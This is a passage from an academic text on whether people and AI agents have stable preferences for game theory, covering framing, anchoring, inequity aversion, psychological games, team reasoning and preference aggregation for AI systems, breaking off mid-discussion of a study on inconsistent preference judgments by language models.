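In the best-known test of description invariance, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. In prospect theory, the difference comes from a change of reference point, which makes the same outcome look like a gain in one description and a loss in the other.

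A project that repeated the experiment with 36 samples in 2014 found the same effect at about half its original size. Some of the effect may come from how people interpret the wording. David Mandel has argued that people can read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and found no effect when the options said "exactly", though later experimenters have disputed this result. If people do take the two descriptions to mean different things, they haven't ranked the same options in two ways.

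A number unrelated to the options may affect how people value them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay. A random draw could make either answer count. If the second answer counted, she bought the product at a randomly drawn price as long as that price was no higher than her stated maximum, so she had no reason to misstate her maximum. For the keyboard, the average maximum was $16 among students whose digits were in the lowest fifth and $56 among those in the highest fifth.

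But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues explain both results by supposing that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. For example, she might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If asked whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, she might happen to say yes. To be consistent, she must then value both wines at $25 or more, and the better one more highly. A person who remembered her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Passing a test like GARP therefore doesn't show that a person had preferences before the test began.

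Later studies found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used random numbers from a computer and found almost no relation between the numbers and what students would pay. For a keyboard, students with the lowest numbers offered about $31 and those with the highest about $28. When students stated selling prices instead, the number had a significant effect for only one of six products and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new experiments and combined the results with the earlier ones. On average, raising the number by $1 raised the price people would pay by about 23 cents. None of the procedural differences they tested explained why Fudenberg and colleagues had found so little effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in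 *Anchoring in Economics*, analysed 53 studies and also found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. Paying subjects according to their answers made no discernible difference.

The effect is therefore probably real, but the original study exaggerates it. It also matters more for some games than others. Row can choose her strategy in the prisoner's dilemma if her ranking of the outcomes is stable, and the students' rankings within a type of product were mostly stable. A bidder in an auction needs to know how much she would pay, and the irrelevant number changed how much the students would pay.

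How long such influences last is unclear. Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first answer fixes their later answers to similar questions. But Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, and that these shifts faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. Yet the preferences returned to what they had been before the decision, so they seem to have been stable in some respect.

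### Whether practice reveals a preference

Plott, who had tried and failed to remove preference reversals, later defended the standard theory in a different way. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers are impulsive. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually people also take into account that others are choosing rationally.

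Market experiments provide some evidence for this. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) compared market and non-market settings and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Slovic, Cox and Grether and another team finally eliminated reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether only with reducing reversals.

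The economist John List studied people who had gained trading experience outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave each person one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference to how people ranked the two, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers did, but only 23% of other visitors. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, experienced traders again showed little attachment to what List had given them, although they didn't trade in such things. People with little attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, but people whom List randomly induced to trade more also became less reluctant to trade.

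People can become consistent with practice without discovering a preference they already had. A gambler who loses money whenever her prices conflict with her choices can learn to make them agree by changing either one. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that people's bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices they had just seen. If the market shapes what people will pay, different markets could train the same person to have different stable preferences. Practice supports Plott's hypothesis only if it leads to the same answer from different starting points.

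Ariely and colleagues tested this with an unpleasant noise, which their subjects could hear before pricing it. They asked some subjects whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then, in nine trials, all subjects stated the lowest payment they would accept. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the others, and experience with the noise didn't reduce the influence of the initial figure. Yoon and colleagues report that a later team failed to reproduce the result. The behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new data were entirely consistent with the original.

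### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Another way to find out whether people have a preference behind their conflicting answers is to show them the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 subjects, most of them students. They first presented axioms of choice as rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. For each rule, subjects could either have it applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves. About 85% preferred to have the axiom applied. Only about 10% accepted rules that contradicted the axioms, such as one requiring someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A, so the subjects weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

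The subjects then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to produce violations. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each of their violations next to the rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were. The percentages for three of the six axioms, and for all six together, were as follows:

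| | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the same way between two lotteries | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining subjects changed something else, such as both the rule and their choices. In total there were 468 violations.

These results support treating many violations as mistakes, especially when a person chooses differently between the same two lotteries on different occasions, but they give much less support to the independence axiom. In an online experiment with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations and changed them to fit its opposite just as often.

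Someone who thinks people construct preferences could reply that the screen showing the conflict is itself another way of asking. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's later answers are better because people have more information by then. The students' treatment of the opposite rules partly supports this assumption. When their choices broke one of these rules, the students changed the choices to fit it in only 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. They were more willing to correct themselves when they had a good reason. But over a third of the conflicts with the real axioms remained, perhaps partly because the students got tired, and a modeller can't tell from those cases what the students prefer.

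### Games whose payoffs depend on a description

Experimenters usually try to fix the payoffs in a game by paying players money. In *If more than Analytical Modeling is Needed to Predict Real Agents' Strategic Interaction*, a paper for researchers in multi-agent systems, Tagiew (2011) describes this as the accepted standard for decades, although psychologists have argued that stable and consistent human preferences are a myth. Money fixes what each player receives, but not how she ranks the outcomes. If her ranking changes with how the game is described, an analyst can't write down her payoffs without knowing which description she is using.

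In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported an experiment in which students played a prisoner's dilemma for money under one of two names. About a third cooperated in the first round when the experimenters called it the Wall Street Game, and about two thirds when they called it the Community Game. The name may have changed what the students wanted. For example, someone who thinks of the game as a community may feel bad about exploiting a partner who cooperates. If this reduces the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 2, Conitzer and Oesterheld's table becomes:

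| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row gets 3p on average by cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) by defecting, so she should cooperate if p is above one half.

But the students may have had payoffs like these under both names, in which case the name changed only what they expected of each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a similar pair of names. The name again affected cooperation when both players moved at once, but not when one player moved after seeing the other's choice or when only one of them controlled her own action. A player who doesn't have to guess what her partner will do can act on her preferences alone, and the name apparently didn't change those. Framing effects in games may therefore sometimes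 leave the payoff table unchanged. This can't explain the disease problem, which has no other player.

When descriptions do change payoffs, a modeller can treat each player's description as private information and analyse a Bayesian game. Suppose each player independently has the community payoffs with probability q and the ordinary ones otherwise. Players with the ordinary payoffs always defect, and those with the community payoffs can cooperate in equilibrium only if q is at least one half. For example, there is an equilibrium in which 60% of players cooperate if q is 0.6, but nobody cooperates if q is 0.4. To predict play, the modeller therefore needs to know how common each description is as well as the payoffs under each.

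In this model, everyone knows about both descriptions. In Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory (1993), some players may be unaware of descriptions that others use. A frame is the set of concepts a player uses to describe her options, and she can choose only actions she can describe. For example, suppose two players each pick one of ten bottles, and both win a prize if they pick the same one. Everyone notices that two bottles are red and eight are white. One of the white bottles has a small tear in its label, which each player notices with probability v.

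A player who hasn't noticed the tear does best to pick a red bottle. She can't tell the two red bottles apart, so she matches another player who picks red with probability 1/2. A player who has noticed the tear can also pick the torn bottle. If everyone who notices the tear picks the torn bottle, each of them wins with probability v, and if they all pick red instead, each wins with probability 1/2. Bacharach assumes that players choose the equilibrium that is best for them, so those who notice the tear pick the torn bottle when v is above 1/2. An odd feature is therefore more useful for coordination the rarer it is and the more likely people are to notice it. An experiment that Bacharach published with Michele Bernasconi in 1997 broadly supported this trade-off between rarity and noticeability.

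Standard theory can't make this prediction from the payoffs, because it treats the ten bottles as interchangeable. But both players have stable preferences, since they always want to match, and only their available actions vary. To cover people who rank the same outcomes differently under different descriptions, the modeller also has to specify payoffs for each frame. The theory doesn't predict which features people will notice either, so the modeller has to measure v separately.

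### Preferences that cost something to find out

Artificial agents can also lack settled preferences for more practical reasons. A trucking company's software may need to solve a hard routing problem to find out what a delivery contract is worth, and may lack the time or computing power to solve it exactly. Other agents have to ask their owners what they want, and the owners have limited patience and may answer differently depending on how they are asked. Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm studied auctions in which agents have to use computing resources to work out their own valuations.

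They showed that this changes even the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others do, so she doesn't need to think about them. But suppose she knows only that the item is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to her. She can pay 1 to find out which, and her only rival will bid r.

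If she doesn't pay, she should bid 5, the average value. She wins if r is below 5, for an expected gain of 5 − r. If she does pay, she bids 10 or 0, and her expected gain before the cost is (10 − r)/2. The difference between the two is what the information is worth to her:

| Rival's bid | Gain without finding out | Gain from finding out, before the cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
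| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She should pay only if r is between 2 and 8. Outside that range, finding out is too unlikely to change whether she wants to win at the rival's price. Her knowledge of her own preferences, and therefore her bid, depends on what she expects her rival to bid.

She may even want to spend money on learning her rival's valuation, r, before her own. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 5, learning her own valuation without knowing r gains her 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average. If she learns r first, she can pay to learn her own valuation only when r is 5, which gains her half of 2.5 − 1, or 0.75, on average. Learning r is therefore worth up to 0.25 to her. Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation.

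Designers would like to prevent agents from computing one another's valuations, since that effort is mostly wasted. In 2005 Larson and Sandholm proved that this isn't possible in general for mechanisms that only ask agents to report valuations. If such a mechanism leaves the computing to the agents and lets their reports affect the result, it gives some of them a reason to compute one another's valuations or to mislead. Game theory can handle agents who have to compute their own preferences, but the modeller has to include their decisions about how to do so as moves in the game. She must also assume that they already have settled preferences about the effort this takes.

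### One person as several players

Preferences can also change simply because time passes. Suppose an agent values everything in the future at half its present value, however distant it is. A task costs 5 when she does it and pays 8 one period later. Beforehand, both the cost and the payment are in the future, so the task is worth (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and she plans to do it. When the task is due, the cost is immediate, so the task is worth −5 + 8/2 = −1. She now prefers not to do it, although she has learned nothing new.

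Impatience alone doesn't cause this. An agent who multiplies values by 0.9 for each period of delay values the task at 2.2 when it is due and at 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 one period earlier. The delay changes the size of the value but not its sign. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if an agent's discounting depends only on the length of the delay, the agent can be sure of keeping to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate.

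Strotz described what other agents might do. Some don't foresee that they will change their minds, so they keep making plans and abandoning them. Others do foresee it, and either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. In 1997 David Laibson modelled such a person as a series of players, one for each period, who share the same wealth but have different preferences. Each self chooses what to do in her own period, given what she expects later selves to do, and Laibson looked for an equilibrium of this game.

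In the task example, the agent's earlier self expects her later self to refuse, so she expects to get 0. She would give up as much as 1.5 to force her later self to do the task. A pledge to pay a fine of more than 1 for not doing it would be enough, since her later self would then prefer to do it. If she wrongly expected to do the task anyway, she would see no reason to make the pledge. With standard preferences, a person deciding alone never gains by restricting her own options, but players in a game often do. In Laibson's model, people protect their savings from their later selves by holding assets that are hard to sell, and easier credit can make them worse off by removing that protection.

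Other players may also profit from the disagreement between selves. In 2006 Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied American health club members who paid over $70 a month for unlimited visits. The members went so seldom that each visit cost them more than $17 on average, when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. One explanation is that they signed up expecting their later selves to be keener on exercise than those selves turned out to be. Some may have chosen the monthly contract to encourage themselves to go, but if so, they overestimated how well it would work.

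A game between selves can have several equilibria, and in some of them a person keeps to her plans without outside help. Suppose the same task comes up repeatedly, and after each occasion there is a probability c of another. Refusal by every self is an equilibrium, because no single self gains by doing the task when the others refuse. Each self could instead do the task as long as all the earlier ones have, with one refusal ending the habit for good. Doing the task then lowers the current self's payoff by 1 but preserves the later tasks, which are worth 1.5 each to her. Their expected value is 1.5c/(1 − c), which is at least 1 if c is at least 0.4, and in that case she should do the task. If every self knows which occasion will be the last, the last self will refuse, so the one before her has nothing to preserve and will refuse too, and so on back to the first. The psychiatrist George Ainslie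 has described personal rules, such as never having a first drink, as bargains of this kind.

If we know the preferences of each self, we can use the model to explain what a person will do, but not to decide which self an adviser should help. No choice suits all three selves, because the one who plans the task values it at 1.5, the one who has to do it values it at −1, and the one who later receives the payment gains 8. Many economists ignore the present bias and count the task as a gain of 8 − 5 = 3. They can point out that every self agrees with this judgement about future tasks.

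This criterion favours the preferences a person has when making a plan, and those aren't always the right ones to follow. Thomas Schelling gave the example of a woman who asks her doctor not to give her an anaesthetic during childbirth, even if she begs for one, and then begs for one. She may have had a better view of her life as a whole when she made the request, but she knows how much childbirth hurts only while it is happening.

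## Outcomes: what the preferences in a game are about

Someone who would pick up $2 from the pavement may turn down $2 from a stranger who is keeping $8 for himself. Her choices conflict if the outcome is defined as only her own money, because she ranks $2 above nothing in one case and below it in the other. The conflict disappears if the outcome also includes what the stranger gets, since she is then comparing different things. Experimenters usually enter only each player's own money in the payoff table, which causes much of the apparent inconsistency in games.

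### Refusing money and sending it to strangers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the share offered or the total sum was larger.

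A proposer may offer 40% out of self-interest, because he fears a refusal. But a responder in a game played once cannot make more money by refusing, so a refusal is better evidence that she cares about something besides her own money.

In 1995 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe tested trust with a game in which a trustor could send any part of her $10 to a trustee, who also had $10. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. A trustee who wants only money returns nothing, so the trustor should send nothing. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) analysed 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depended partly on whether the other player was simulated.

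In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from the whole literature that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind and are not purely self-interested.

### Inequity aversion

The best-known model of such preferences comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. If player i gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

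- x − α(y − x) if she is behind
- x − β(x − y) if she is ahead

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. One with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible, so they require β to be below 1. They also assume β is at least 0 and no larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. α has no upper limit. With an α of 4, a player who is behind will give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25. In larger groups, each player compares herself with every other player and averages the results.

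Adding an aversion to inequality changes what players want but leaves the rest of the theory unchanged. Suppose a proposer offers a responder $s out of $10, and both get nothing if she refuses. If s is below 5, accepting leaves her behind by 10 − 2s, so she accepts if s is at least α(10 − 2s), where α measures how much she minds each dollar of being behind. With an α of 1, she refuses anything below $3.33. She accepts $5 however large α is, so a proposer never needs to offer more than half to avoid a refusal. Fehr and Schmidt report that proposers almost never offer more than half.

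The same preferences can produce selfish behaviour in a market. Suppose a proposer makes the same low offer to several responders and will deal with one of those who accept. A responder who refuses while somebody else accepts gets nothing and doesn't make the result any fairer. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some competitive conditions, one selfish player can lead many strongly inequity-averse players to act selfishly. Conversely, when players can pay to punish those who contribute nothing to a common fund, a few inequity-averse players may give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

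In the prisoner's dilemma of Conitzer and Oesterheld, suppose the numbers are dollars. A player who defects alone is ahead by 4, which costs her 4β, and one who cooperates alone is behind by 4, which costs her 4α:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −4α, 4 − 4β |
| Defect | 4 − 4β, −4α | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row prefers to cooperate when 3 is more than 4 − 4β, or when β is above 1/4. If Column defects, Row prefers to defect whatever her α, since 1 is more than −4α. So if both players have a β above 1/4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The payoffs suggested earlier for the Community Game are the case where β is 1/2 and α is 0.

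*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. The mean was 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, with a 95% probability that the true mean for guilt lies between 0.212 and 0.366. A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, found no compelling evidence of publication bias. A player with these mean values would answer cooperation with cooperation, since 0.290 is above 1/4. But if both players move at once, she should cooperate only if she is at least 94% sure that the other player will, because cooperating alone would leave her so far behind. Envy and guilt also vary a lot between people and between experimental tasks, so the means can't show how many people have a guilt value above 1/4.

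### The same people in different games

If α and β describe what a person wants, they should stay the same when she moves to another game. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) tested this by having 72 people play four games without learning any results until the end. The analysis covered the 61 people whose answers gave clear estimates.

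They estimated each person's envy from the lowest offer she would accept in an ultimatum game. To estimate guilt, they asked her to choose between £20 for herself with nothing for the other player, and equal payments to both, which varied in size. For example, a person who gives up the £20 for £12 each but not for £11 each has a guilt parameter β of about 0.43.

Blanco and colleagues then predicted the same people's decisions in other games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's move. If both cooperated, each got £14. If only the second player defected, she got £17 and the first player got £7. After the first player cooperated, defecting was worth 17 − 10β to the second player and cooperating was worth 14, so the model predicts that she defects if her β is below 0.3. In another game, two players could contribute to a common fund, and the model predicts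 that people with a β below 0.3 contribute nothing.

| Decision | People predicted to make it | People who made it | Rate among those predicted | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing to the fund | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first player | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Defect after the other cooperates | 20 | 38 | 80% | 54% |

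In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals don't differ significantly, but the model hardly identifies which people will make the decision. The last row shows the opposite. Far more people defected than the model predicts, but those with low guilt were more likely to do so. (In the first two rows, the model allows the remaining people to go either way, depending on their beliefs. The third row assumes that first players know how guilt varies among the others.)

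Although the model failed to predict individuals' choices, those choices weren't necessarily random. Twenty of the 61 people behaved consistently across the games. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, while eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives matter in different games and that α and β capture each of them only roughly. A person's dislike of being behind may have little to do with her willingness to return a favour. The model is therefore more useful for predicting a large group's average behaviour than a particular opponent's.

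### Caring about intentions and expectations

α and β leave out a player's concern with why the other player acted as he did. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers chose between two offers. Responders refused an 8–2 split 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but only 9% of the time when his only alternative was to keep all 10. The money was the same in both cases, so no utility function over the two players' money can explain the difference.

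Matthew Rabin's 1993 model includes intentions in a player's utility. A player is kind if he gives the other player more than the midpoint between the most and the least he believes he could give her. If Column expects Row to cooperate, he can give her 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the midpoint is 1.5. Cooperating gives her 1.5 more than the midpoint, which is half of the range, so his kindness is 1/2. If he defects, it is −1/2. Row's utility is her money plus his kindness × (1 + her kindness).

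If Row expects Column to be kind, cooperating gives her 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 and defecting gives her 4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 4.25, so she defects. If the amounts of money were a tenth as large, cooperating would give her 1.05 and defecting 0.65, so she would cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in this model only when the stakes are low enough. If a rule forced Column to cooperate, his kindness would be zero and Row would defect at any stakes. An inequity-averse Row with a β above 1/4 would still cooperate.

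Row's payoff in Rabin's model depends on what she thinks Column expects of her, so a table of outcomes can't represent it. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had introduced such games in 1989 and called them psychological games, in which utility can depend on beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and so on. In equilibrium, all of these beliefs must match what the players do. A game can have many equilibria even when only one person makes a decision. For example, if a passenger wants to tip a taxi driver exactly what the driver expects, any tip is an equilibrium as long as the driver expects it.

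It can be hard to tell whether a player is motivated by inequality or by another player's beliefs. A trustee might return money because she dislikes unequal results, or because she would feel guilty about disappointing a trustor who expected it. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, compared these explanations in a small trust game by doubling the trustor's initial allocation. Trustees shared 44.1% of the time with the original allocation and 20.3% with the doubled one. This fits inequity aversion, since sharing with a richer trustor leaves the trustee further behind.

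### When surprise rules out equilibrium

Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that psychological games have equilibria if utility changes continuously with beliefs. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) shows what can happen when it doesn't. In one example, Bob wants to propose to Alice only if it will surprise her. Suppose first that his utility is 1 − a if he proposes and a if he doesn't, where a is the probability she assigns to a proposal. There is an equilibrium in which he proposes with probability 1/2 and she expects this, because both choices then give him the same utility.

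Now suppose that Bob cares only whether Alice is certain of a proposal. If he always proposes, she is certain, and he would rather wait. If he proposes with any lower probability, she isn't certain, and he would rather propose every time. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma between players who hate to live up to low expectations, and so want to cooperate only when the other player is certain they will defect.

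Bjorndahl and colleagues attach utility to complete descriptions of a situation in a fixed language. A player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference between them. A language that can express only which strategies the players chose gives an ordinary game, and one that can also express their beliefs gives a psychological game. A coarse language can also explain choices that seem inconsistent. A shopper whose language groups prices into ranges may care about the difference between $299 and $300 but not between $300 and $301. If the ranges are wider for larger sums, she may drive across town to save $50 on a suitcase but not on a car.

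Bjorndahl and colleagues think people often sort beliefs into a few categories, such as expecting a proposal or not, so they see the missing equilibria as a possible fault in the concept of equilibrium. They suggest asking instead which strategies are best replies to some beliefs, if everyone believes that everyone else is rational. At least one strategy always passes this test if each player's utility depends on a finite list of statements. But in the altered prisoner's dilemma both strategies pass, so the test doesn't predict which one a player will choose.

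### Whether redescription can rescue any behaviour

A modeller who can appeal to fairness, intentions and expectations has many more ways to redescribe the options until any behaviour looks consistent. The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

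Maurice's preferences seem cyclic. He could reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from doing so after turning down Rome. Broome answers that we should treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. So Maurice can appeal to the cowardice of turning down the mountains only if it is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other.

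By this test, the responder who turns down $2 is consistent, because unfair treatment is a reason to value the same money differently. The gamblers in Las Vegas who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other are inconsistent, because being asked for a price instead of a choice gives them no reason to value a bet differently. The Allais choices are harder to judge, because someone who wins nothing after giving up a certain million may feel worse than someone who was never likely to win. Whether the choices are consistent depends on whether this regret is reasonable.

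Broome's requirement is a problem for economists who refuse to argue about tastes, because they have to decide which preferences are reasonable before they can say whether someone is consistent. It also leaves some preferences that choices can't reveal. For example, nobody can offer Maurice a direct choice between staying at home as a coward and staying at home without having turned down the mountains. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method has the same difficulty because it has to place outcomes in lotteries, and an experimenter can't put an outcome like "$2 from a proposer who could have offered $5" in any lottery they choose, as they could with $2 alone.

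Modellers can set a more practical limit by requiring that parameters estimated in one game predict behaviour in another. Inequity aversion partly passes this test. Blanco and colleagues found a distribution of envy close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed from earlier experiments, but the model mostly failed to predict how the same individual would behave across games. Consistent choices within one kind of game, like those of Andreoni and Miller's students, don't show that the estimated parameters will predict behaviour in other kinds. Blanco and colleagues expect a model fitted to one game to work only in games where the same motives dominate, and these games are hard to identify in advance.

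The two requirements test different things, since a person's irrational habit may predict her behaviour in many games, and she may have a good reason for a preference that comes up only once. Broome's requirement is more useful for advising players, and the empirical one is more useful for predicting play.

### Preferences that belong to a group

Some behaviour remains puzzling however we describe the outcomes. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose high or low. Both get 2 if they both choose high, 1 if they both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Choosing high seems obvious, but both choosing low is also an equilibrium. High is a best reply only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player's best reply depends on the same kind of expectation. Inequity aversion doesn't explain why players would choose high, because they always get equal amounts.

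Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games sometimes reason as members of a team. Each player asks what they should do together, rather than what she should do given what the other player will do. She finds the combination that is best for the group and does her part in it, so in Hi-Lo she chooses high. This reasoning uses the group's ranking of outcomes, but it isn't enough for each player to adopt that ranking as her own, because she would still face two equilibria and have no reason to expect one over the other.

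Team reasoning can also lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the group values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1, and one player exploiting the other at 0. Each player reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise defects. The group's expected value is 3w² + (1 − w)² if team members cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/2. Bacharach allowed for this kind of uncertainty about who is on the team. On Sugden's account, a person has reason to do her part only if she has some assurance that the others will do theirs.

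The evidence for team reasoning is mixed. In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, including Sugden, published two experiments on coordination. One supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players assume that their opponents reason less deeply than they do and respond accordingly.

If people do reason this way, a modeller has to know which group a player identifies with, as well as what she wants for herself. The modeller can then no longer assume a well-defined identity, which Conitzer listed alongside well-defined preferences. A group's preferences can also be intransitive even when each member's are transitive. For example, if three people hold the rankings that Jim's adviser had on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and they decide by majority vote, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

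## AI agents: preferences designed, delegated or formed in training

An artificial agent may suit game theory better than a person does if a programmer writes its utility function, because the programmer then knows exactly what it maximises. Somebody still has to decide what the function should reward. An agent that acts for an owner needs to know the owner's preferences, which may be incomplete or depend on how the agent asks. Many agents now run on language models, which are programs trained to predict text, and their choices come from their training rather than from a utility function that anyone wrote.

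### Preferences that designers choose

When the stakes are high, Conitzer expects designers to want more than one opinion about what an agent should prefer. They could ask some of the people affected what the system should aim for and merge the answers into one objective. Researchers have tried this for kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients, and for emergency decisions by self-driving cars.

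In the standard theory of voting, each voter ranks all the options, but a self-driving car can meet far too many situations for anyone to rank. Conitzer proposes asking people for exchange rates instead. For example, someone might consider saving 100 patients of one type as valuable as saving 103 of another. This assumes that the values of saving different patients can be added together, which Conitzer accepts only as a starting point.

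Exchange rates have to fit together. If one A is worth two B, and one B is worth three C, then one A must be worth six C. A group's answers can break this rule even when each member's answers obey it:

| | One A in B | One B in C | One A in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second person | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Third person | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At the median rates, one A is worth five C directly but six C by way of B. A trader could give an agent with these rates five C for one A, trade the A back for two B, and trade the two B for six C. The agent would consider each trade fair but end up one C short.

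Geometric means avoid this conflict. If we multiply the three answers in each column and take the cube root, one A is worth 2 B, one B is worth about 2.47 C, and one A is worth about 4.93 C, which is the product of the other two rates. But people who know how the designers will merge their answers can choose them strategically, which makes them players in a game too, and geometric means are easier to manipulate than medians. If the third person claimed that one A was worth 4,000 B instead of 4, the geometric mean would rise from 2 to 20, while the median would stay at 2.

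The best preferences for an agent may also differ from those of its designer. Conitzer cites an argument that people are unlikely to buy self-driving cars that don't put their occupants first. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, selling ones that favor their occupants could save more lives overall, because more people would buy them. A designer who cares equally about everyone might therefore build cars that put their occupants first.

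### Preferences estimated for someone else

A shopping agent has to estimate what its owner would pay for things. Some recent systems give a language model a description of what the owner wants, have it answer numerical questions on her behalf, and fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any single utility function can fit such answers. The study put 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times.

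Some questions were about the most the person would pay for an item, and others were about how much the price of one offer would have to change to make her indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that she would pay up to $500 for a direct flight and $350 for one with a stop, and the tickets cost $400 and $300. By those answers, she gains $100 from the direct flight and $50 from the other, so the flight with a stop would have to be $50 cheaper to match it. If the model is asked for that price change directly and answers that the flight with a stop could be $20 more expensive before she was indifferent, the agent will buy the direct ticket if it used the first kind of question and the ticket with a stop if it used the second.

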